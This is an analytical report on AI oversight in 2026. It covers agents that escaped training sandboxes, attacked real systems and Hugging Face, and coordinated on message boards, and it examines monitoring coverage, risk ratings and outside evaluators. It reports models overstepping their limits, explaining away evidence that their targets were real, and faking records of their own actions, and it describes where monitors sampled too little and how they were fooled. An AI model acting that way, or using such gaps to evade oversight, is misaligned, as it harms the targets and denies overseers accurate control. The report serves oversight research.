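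On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the system that should have shut down the run failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that a person ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

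Detection time had fallen from eight days to 15 minutes, so most of the remaining delay came from the people responding. They took five times the 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts, possibly because they were waiting for a machine to act. A company that relies on automatic shutdown needs a clear rule for what people do when it fails, and should practise this with staged alerts, including at night.

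Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. This time it paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. At about the same time, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This response was very different from the one the two employees had described.

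### Whether containment treats the lesser problem

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation. By the end of August the company blamed both operational security and two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

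Critics thought from the start that alignment was the bigger problem. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the most important failure in both companies' incidents, ahead of supervision and infrastructure. In his view, a model fails the test when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not the attack works. A well-aligned model would have noticed the open connection, stopped and told someone. If so, better sandboxes mainly hide the fault in the model, and they will stop working once models can escape them.

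Anthropic's later assessment gives the critics considerable support. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Adding hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility, but no less likely to continue. It gave up its original plan only when told unambiguously that the system was live, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

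The assessment also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that run from different points, the model kept attacking in most of the replays. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it had written. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, although more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

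Evidence also suggests that the test set-up affected the models' behaviour. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the test permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been closed as intended.

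Containment shouldn't come second in a test, even though the critics are probably right that alignment is the more serious problem in the long run. Companies run these tests before they know how a model behaves, so they can't rely on its good behaviour to keep the test safe. They also run the tests on a very large scale, so even if 99% of agents behaved well, a test with 20,000 agents would still include 200 that didn't. Some agents on OpenAI's message board refused to join the attack because they thought it was wrong, but hundreds of others carried on without them. When testers use a helpful-only version, they have deliberately removed some of the training that might make a model refuse.

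Anthropic's newer models do better but still need supervision. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Better containment could also make the alignment problem harder to see. If a stronger sandbox stops every escape, the number of incidents falls to zero even if the models try as often as before. Companies should therefore count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, and treat each attempt as a fault in the model that needs explaining.

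## Measuring whether oversight is keeping pace

A company may report no incidents because its safeguards are good or because it hasn't looked for any. Until late July 2026, Anthropic knew of no hacking test in which its models had attacked real companies. It found three cases within two days of starting to search.

A written policy doesn't show whether oversight works. Judging that requires separate evidence on whether each control is well designed, operates as described, and produces the intended result, because a control can do well on one of these and badly on another.

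### Design, operation and result

Judging an oversight design requires someone who knows the system to try to get around it. METR (2026) describes such an exercise at Anthropic in a June progress report. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of an AI model, he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors read a model's reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his notes. The design therefore depends on models having to write out their plans, and would weaken if they learned to plan without doing so.

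Checking whether a control operates as described mostly means examining records. A design review would probably have approved Anthropic's biology filters, and a test on the public product would have shown them working, but they blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms for eleven months. The company has to check each route to the model separately and repeatedly, because someone may have added an exemption since the last check.

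Human approval of agents' commands can operate as designed and still fail. Anthropic's testers approved or rejected every request, but blocked only about one in seven dangerous commands. Companies can detect this kind of failure by staging incidents, such as a planted bug or a simulated theft, and counting how many of them staff catch.

A few staged failures give only a rough upper limit on how often staff miss real ones. If staff catch all 20 staged failures in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a team that misses 14% has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 staged failures without a miss.

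### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Share of actions, code or other output that a person, or a system under a person's supervision, checks | Share of planted flaws that reviewers catch, for each kind of work |
| Detection latency | Time from the start of a failure until the company notices | What revealed the failure, and how long it took to stop |
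| Standing access | Number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems | Hours of temporary access, and the share of requests refused |
| Backlog of unfixed flaws | Known flaws still open, by severity | Age of the oldest serious flaw, and an estimate of flaws nobody has found |
| Security exercises | Share of staged attacks that staff stop | Who designed the attacks, and whether the defenders had warning |
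| Threshold gap | Time from a model reaching a capability threshold until the required protection works | The date on which the company could first no longer rule out a crossing |

A single coverage figure can be a poor measure of oversight, as Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use shows. According to ai.rud.is, the company's more thorough monitor, which reads both prompts and answers, sampled 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. Roughly half of the text from common agent software reached this monitor at some point, so Anthropic could truthfully have reported coverage of about half. But the hacking incidents that led it to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The three July cases came from six test runs, and a random sample would have needed to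 cover about 39% of runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those six. Anthropic has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

People read far fewer sessions still. Software filters the monitors' alerts, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week, or one for every 600 agents running on Anthropic's main platform in August. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's evaluations it also threw out most of the real problems. If the monitors catch 90% of problems and the filter passes on 45% of those, people see only about 40% of all problems. A company can also raise its coverage figure by leaving work out of the total. For example, the unlogged agent that deleted other people's jobs at Anthropic would not have lowered a figure calculated from logs.

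Counting accounts with standing access has a similar weakness. Replacing 200 personal accounts with one shared account lowers the count but makes the system worse, because nobody can then tell who did what. One automated account may also serve a thousand agents. Temporary permissions that renew themselves every morning are effectively standing access, so the hours of access matter as well as the number of accounts.

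The backlog of flaws rises when a company searches harder, so a manager who wants a smaller backlog can search less or reclassify serious flaws as minor. A better measure would include the flaws nobody has found yet. Two teams can estimate these by searching the same system independently. If one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 of these are the same, then the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. The teams have found 140 between them, so about 60 remain. If both teams use the same AI model to search, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

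Staged attacks are the best evidence about results, but the company usually decides what counts as an attack. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, leaves out sophisticated insiders and states, and an exercise that does the same provides no evidence about defenses against them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies explain how they have stress-tested their safeguards, including whether they have tried to make a model consistently fool its monitors. The paper also cites evidence that employees perform better when they expect an audit. It rightly counts this as a benefit of disclosure, but it also means that an exercise staff know about will overstate how well they normally perform.

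The threshold gap is the easiest measure to manipulate, because the company can redefine the threshold and decides when a model has crossed it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026, and disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to respond to an obviously risky model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, outsiders can learn very little from the official date of a crossing.

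### The pace calculation

Coverage, which is review capacity divided by AI activity, can fall without anyone deciding to review less. Suppose activity doubles every four months and capacity doubles every twelve. After a year, activity has grown eightfold and capacity twofold, so coverage is a quarter of what it was.

More generally, if activity doubles every A months and capacity every R months, coverage halves every 1 ÷ (1/A − 1/R) months. If activity doubles every 4 months and capacity every 12, coverage halves every 6 months. The table starts with a team that reads 800 of 1,000 actions a day.

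| Month | Actions a day | Reviewed | Coverage | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 200 |
| 6 | 2,800 | 1,130 | 40% | 1,700 |
| 12 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 20% | 6,400 |
| 24 | 64,000 | 3,200 | 5% | 60,800 |

Coverage falls to a quarter in the first year, but the amount of unreviewed work, which is closer to what matters for safety, grows 32-fold. The team's manager would see its output double and might well think the year was going well.

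If activity doubles every six months, a team that can review twice the current activity will keep full coverage for six months before it starts to fall behind, and one that can review four times as much will keep it for a year. A company that tracks the ratio of review capacity to activity has that much notice to find a better method.

The real rates may be much worse than in the example. If Anthropic's review capacity grew only with headcount, and the work to review grew as fast as the list-price value of its internal Claude use, coverage would halve every five weeks. The capacity of AI reviewers can grow as fast as the agents' output, but human judgement of what those reviewers flag, which includes the 50 sessions a week, doesn't.

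Doubling times also change. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If activity sped up in proportion, from doubling every four months to about every two, coverage after a year would be around a thirtieth of its starting level. A company should therefore recalculate the rates every month from its own logs, because a plan based on last year's rate could be badly wrong.

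The same arithmetic applies to the time it takes to detect a failure. If agents do eight times as much work per day by the end of the year, a company that took 24 hours to notice a failure at the start of the year needs to notice one within three hours to limit the damage to the same amount.

### How long the failures of 2026 lasted

| Failure | Time before those responsible noticed | Time to stop it after that |
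|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches a public chatbot, September | 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |
| Agents act against real targets in an AISI test, July | Up to three days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Eight days | Up to nine days, when staff found another copy of the model |
| Contractors use an improperly obtained key to reach Mythos Preview, April | About two weeks | 90 minutes |
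| Anthropic's models attack real companies during tests, from April | About three months | Same day |
| An earlier case of the same kind, January | About seven months | Test already over |
| Biology filters off for Anthropic's contractors, from May 2025 | Nine to eleven months | At most about two months |

Detection usually took much longer than the response. In the two fastest cases, an automatic alert reached staff while the agents were still running. Staff found the three-month and seven-month cases only by going back through old records, once after OpenAI's disclosure and once while collecting transcripts for METR. The Office of Rep. Casar told Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the July cases. That criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time, which sampled too little of the relevant traffic.

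These figures depend on which event the count starts from. OpenAI's figure of eight days would be nearly eight weeks if counted from the unauthorised internet access in May. A company that wants to report a shorter time will count from the event its monitors recognised.

Latency also covers only the failures that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's worst figure for its hacking tests rose from three months to seven because it searched more thoroughly, so a company that never looked would have had a better record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of an internet connection, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again. Checking a search against known incidents is sensible, but four cases make a small test. A search that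 missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

### Grading companies from their documents

Outsiders rarely have logs or staged attacks to work from, so most of them grade what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so a company can point to the exact judgment it thinks is unfair.

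Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | What the criteria look for | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find both known and unknown dangers, and models of how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
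| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Protections specified in advance, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent challenge, audit and openness | 20% | 75% |

The four parts appear to count about equally, since the simple average of the figures in the last column is 53.75% and the published overall figure is 54%. That weighting reflects a judgement about what matters most. Another rater could reasonably give governance more weight, or fail outright any policy that sets no limit on acceptable risk.

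A company that adopted the promises its competitors have already made could score 54%, triple the median, which makes it hard to argue that such promises are impractical. The largest gap is in governance. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

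Some of these findings have held up well. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers they had not already listed. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating on a message board, and the people in charge of the response didn't recognise the danger.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean good practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what it has written down, and that they score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. When the ratings appeared in December 2025, the biology filters on the contractors' platforms at Anthropic, the top-scoring company, had been off for about seven months. Anthropic didn't know this, and nobody could have learned it from the policy.

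Grading documents can also understate a company's caution. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause ought to lower its score for risk treatment, but someone grading only documents would miss the pauses the company has made since then without any rule requiring them.

Legal penalties may also make policies vaguer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. A company can break a promise to reach SL3 by a certain date, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures." Until the law also requires some minimum content, a company's lawyers will have good reason to prefer vague wording, even though it scores worst.

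The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers more than written policies. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, while their own rating uses 65 criteria for the policy alone. The wider scope helps when a company's conduct differs from its policy. But outsiders can usually see conduct only when a company discloses it or an incident exposes it, so a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that hides them. Changes over time are probably the most useful part of either rating, particularly when a company has weakened a specific promise.

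People who work on AI companies' safety reports don't always trust them. David Robinson led the writing of the reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thinks rules and laws are not enough without a change in culture. He is one former employee, and others may disagree, but few people were better placed to compare the reports with the work behind them.

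### Anthropic's assessment of itself

A risk report contains far more about practice than a policy does, though, as GovAI observed, it still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July and rates each of four dangers.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low | Hacking incidents, chiefly the AISI test |
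| Automated AI research | Low | Low, with less confidence | Task-based tests no longer register improvement |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low | Discovery of the missing filters |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change in rating |

The correction to the February rating is the most informative entry because it shows a company finding that a published assessment was wrong when it was made. One of four ratings needed correcting within six months. That is a small sample, but several years of such records would help outsiders decide how far to trust the company's next report.

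The change in the misalignment rating is harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution, so a reader can't work out the rating from the arguments. The category also changed, since the equivalent section of the February report dealt with "sabotage". Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". If "low" covers risks from one in 1,000 to one in 50, for example, the risk could grow twentyfold without the rating changing.

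To support the misalignment rating, Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It treats the risk from each as the probability that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It then makes eight claims about these quantities, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably stop most of the harm from the other kinds.

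Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but finds the arguments for them weaker than he expected. He says the multiplication is true by definition but not much use to someone who can't estimate the quantities. The claims are also not independent. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert abilities, so eight claims provide much less assurance than eight separate safeguards would. Anthropic also rates the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in one of the eight, so the total could not have been "very low" in any case.

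Mowshowitz's strongest objection is about monitoring. Anthropic infers, partly from its monitoring, that it would have noticed widespread misalignment. Yet it didn't notice its models attacking real companies during tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic could reply that everyday coding work is much better monitored than those tests were, and that widespread misalignment would by definition appear there too. That is a reasonable defence against widespread misalignment, but it doesn't help much with a model that misbehaves only where monitoring is thin. Mowshowitz would lean towards rating the overall risk "medium".

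### What METR accepted and what it questioned

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Mowshowitz's summary was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This supports Anthropic's rating, although reviewers who see only the company's account can check whether its argument is coherent but not whether the monitors caught what the company thinks they caught. METR did this review under older terms. The newer ones, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026),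 give it much wider access.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not.

The threshold is reached when AI itself doubles the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values below and above the threshold. METR also attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 70% of the increase, a figure invented for illustration, the central estimate would be 1.6 times the old pace and the top of the range about 2.3 times. Benchmark scores are also only a proxy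 for progress, and another measure could give a different result.

Anthropic gave weight to a different kind of evidence, a test of whether its models could find the root cause of past problems that its staff had solved. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview already diagnosed reliably. Model 2, the strongest model in the report, solved 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would solve about 85%. This is good evidence that Model 2 can't do the researchers' whole job, but it has little bearing on whether AI has doubled the pace, since a tool can make researchers twice as fast long before it can replace them.

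The risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning. It fears a runaway process in which AI improves AI, with an effect within a year like that of multiplying computing power at least a thousandfold. The date of the crossing still matters because Anthropic's policy ties security and monitoring plans to this threshold, along with a promise to delay development if the company is clearly ahead. On METR's reading, the threshold gap may have begun by mid-July, while on Anthropic's it had not begun. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and must also bear the consequences, so METR's doubt about the crossing is more useful than its agreement on the risk rating.

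Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its rivals move faster, which is a legitimate reason in a report about speeding up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

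Review can change a company's account as well as endorse it. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the automated research section of the February report, and the updated one anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. But both came out in May, about three months after the report. METR's review of the August section came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date that report covers. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models.

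## Checking by people outside the company

METR could challenge how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold only because Anthropic had agreed to show METR private data. In most outside checking of frontier developers, the company likewise chooses who checks and what they see. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a common outline for outside checking when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

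### The four layers of the White House accord

The accord asks every company that trains or deploys frontier models to set up four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The case in which Anthropic left biology filters off for its contractors helps show what each layer adds.

A company's own controls are the first check on its models. They monitor the models during training and use, and are meant to keep them from hacking other systems. The staff who run these controls see only what the controls report, so they miss any conversation that never reaches a filter.

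An internal team that tests the controls would have found that the filters were off if it had tested the contractors' platform once. But such a team will probably work from the company's own list of routes to its models, and if nobody had listed that platform, the team would not have tested it.

An independent auditor or evaluator can question the list itself. One that works with several companies can also check whether a problem found at one exists at the others. For its early 2026 risk report, METR had access to four developers' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Irregular's flawed hacking test affected several of its customers, so an auditor working with two of them would have had a good chance of spotting it.

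An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. Its members can see whether executives fixed a problem or postponed it, and can demand an explanation, even though they will understand the technology less well than the people below them.

Large banks usually separate the staff who manage risks from the internal auditors, who report to the board. The accord gives both jobs to one internal team. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the team must check that the controls work and ensure "that any issues are remediated". Because the team is responsible for the repairs, it has a reason to report them as complete even if they aren't.

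The accord also leaves most practical questions open. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. Its four clauses don't specify how often an auditor must come, what the auditor may see, whether anyone will publish the findings, or what makes an auditor independent, so a company could arguably comply by hiring a consultant for a week each year. The clauses also don't mention the theft of model weights.

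Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

### What a board committee can do

A board committee's strength depends on its power over the executives. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, so a committee there is better protected. OpenAI's safety and security committee, formed in 2024, can halt a release.

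The accord doesn't specify who hires the AI auditor. If the chief executive does, the auditor's next contract will depend on the chief executive's goodwill. US law on company accounts offers a model for avoiding this. Since 2002, it has required the audit committee of a listed company, not its executives, to hire and oversee the outside accountant.

A committee that meets every three months may also act too slowly. An auditor's finding will wait six weeks on average before the directors discuss it, and a new model may be in use by then. Auditors therefore need a way to reach the committee between meetings without going through management. The committee also needs a list of unresolved findings with the date of each, because directors who can't judge a monitoring system can still ask why a serious problem has been open for five months.

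### Six days inside OpenAI

The value of an outside check depends mostly on access. In the investigation that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data, for six days in all.

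The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. According to METR, the investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used since May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or how the company handled the incident. The public knows about the missed warnings in June only from OpenAI and its employees.

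The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on data from its staff. The first set had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that they could learn little from this set about agents that stayed out of the attack. On their last visit, they got 1,196 transcripts chosen more simply, by whether the agent had touched the message board.

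They then tested whether the data was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other auditors could copy this method, because it can reveal missing records without searching the company's computers. It would not reveal records missing from both the board and the transcripts, and both came from OpenAI.

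Reading the data was harder still, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read fewer than four million-token transcripts, out of about 1,300 transcripts in all. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

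Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR said the same in its report and warned that the agents' biases had probably influenced its impressions.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had shut off access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody outside the company could test whether the model would attack again under different instructions.

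OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from what the text noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted, as few auditors do, that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive findings, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that worry.

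Critics complained that the investigation's scope was far too narrow and that OpenAI had too much control over the text. They are right about the scope, and an investigation this limited should not count as a check on OpenAI's oversight. But the investigators did learn a lot about the agents, including how many took part and why. They also found that around 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, which every company that monitors agents by reading transcripts needs to know.

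In a second exercise during the same weeks, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of agents. They saw internal code and documentation, which is deeper access than the incident investigators had. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked with escorts, on devices that never left the building. They found several flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and the two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

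### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR's July proposal for investigating such incidents included three questions beyond those OpenAI allowed. The first is whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and answering it requires records of other incidents. The second is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and investigators need to run the model in altered versions of the event to find out. The third is how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it. An investigator could test saved copies of the model from different stages of training to find when the behaviour appeared, then study what the model was training on at the time.

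In October METR added conditions for its work with developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said outside experimenters should ideally have the same access as an employee studying the same questions, including access to training code.

When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a US air accident, it can demand records and testimony, and it relies on the airline and the manufacturer for technical help. But those companies do not take part in its analysis, and the board decides what to publish. OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates, the questions and the redactions when it was under investigation.

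### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try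 to share those details after an internal review when the question justifies it. The six are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

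METR is the only organisation on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, so Anthropic still controls whether this outside review of its biological risk rating is published.

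OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes the terms at length.

| Host and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Time and people | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
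| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people, four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI may withhold information |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One run; a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | May not publish results about internal-only models |
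| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how interview rules can limit what outside assessors learn and publish. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. They can publish something they learned from an employee only if they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is valuable, but employees will probably not bring complaints about management to the assessors if the company has to be involved.

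Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said interviews "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

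OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation. The stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The public can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but even if they were, employees who hear about them will be more careful with assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, nobody had a good answer.

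These are useful projects with capable organisations, and OpenAI started them voluntarily, but they don't amount to employee-like access. As thezvi observes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is arguably an embedded evaluator's most important job. Goodfire's work looks more like a research contract than an audit.

### How far the bank comparison goes

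Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

Resident examiners work in fairly similar ways. They stay for years, attend meetings, read internal reports and learn whom to ask. They can therefore notice when the company changes its account of how its systems fit together, whereas an evaluator who comes for two days has to accept that account.

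US bank examiners have much more power over banks than METR has over Anthropic. Examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, examine all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. The regulators they work for can fine the bank, remove executives or order it to stop a practice. From 2018 until 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be a cap on its computing power until it fixed its monitoring. METR can ask Anthropic to fix something and can publish Anthropic's answer, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

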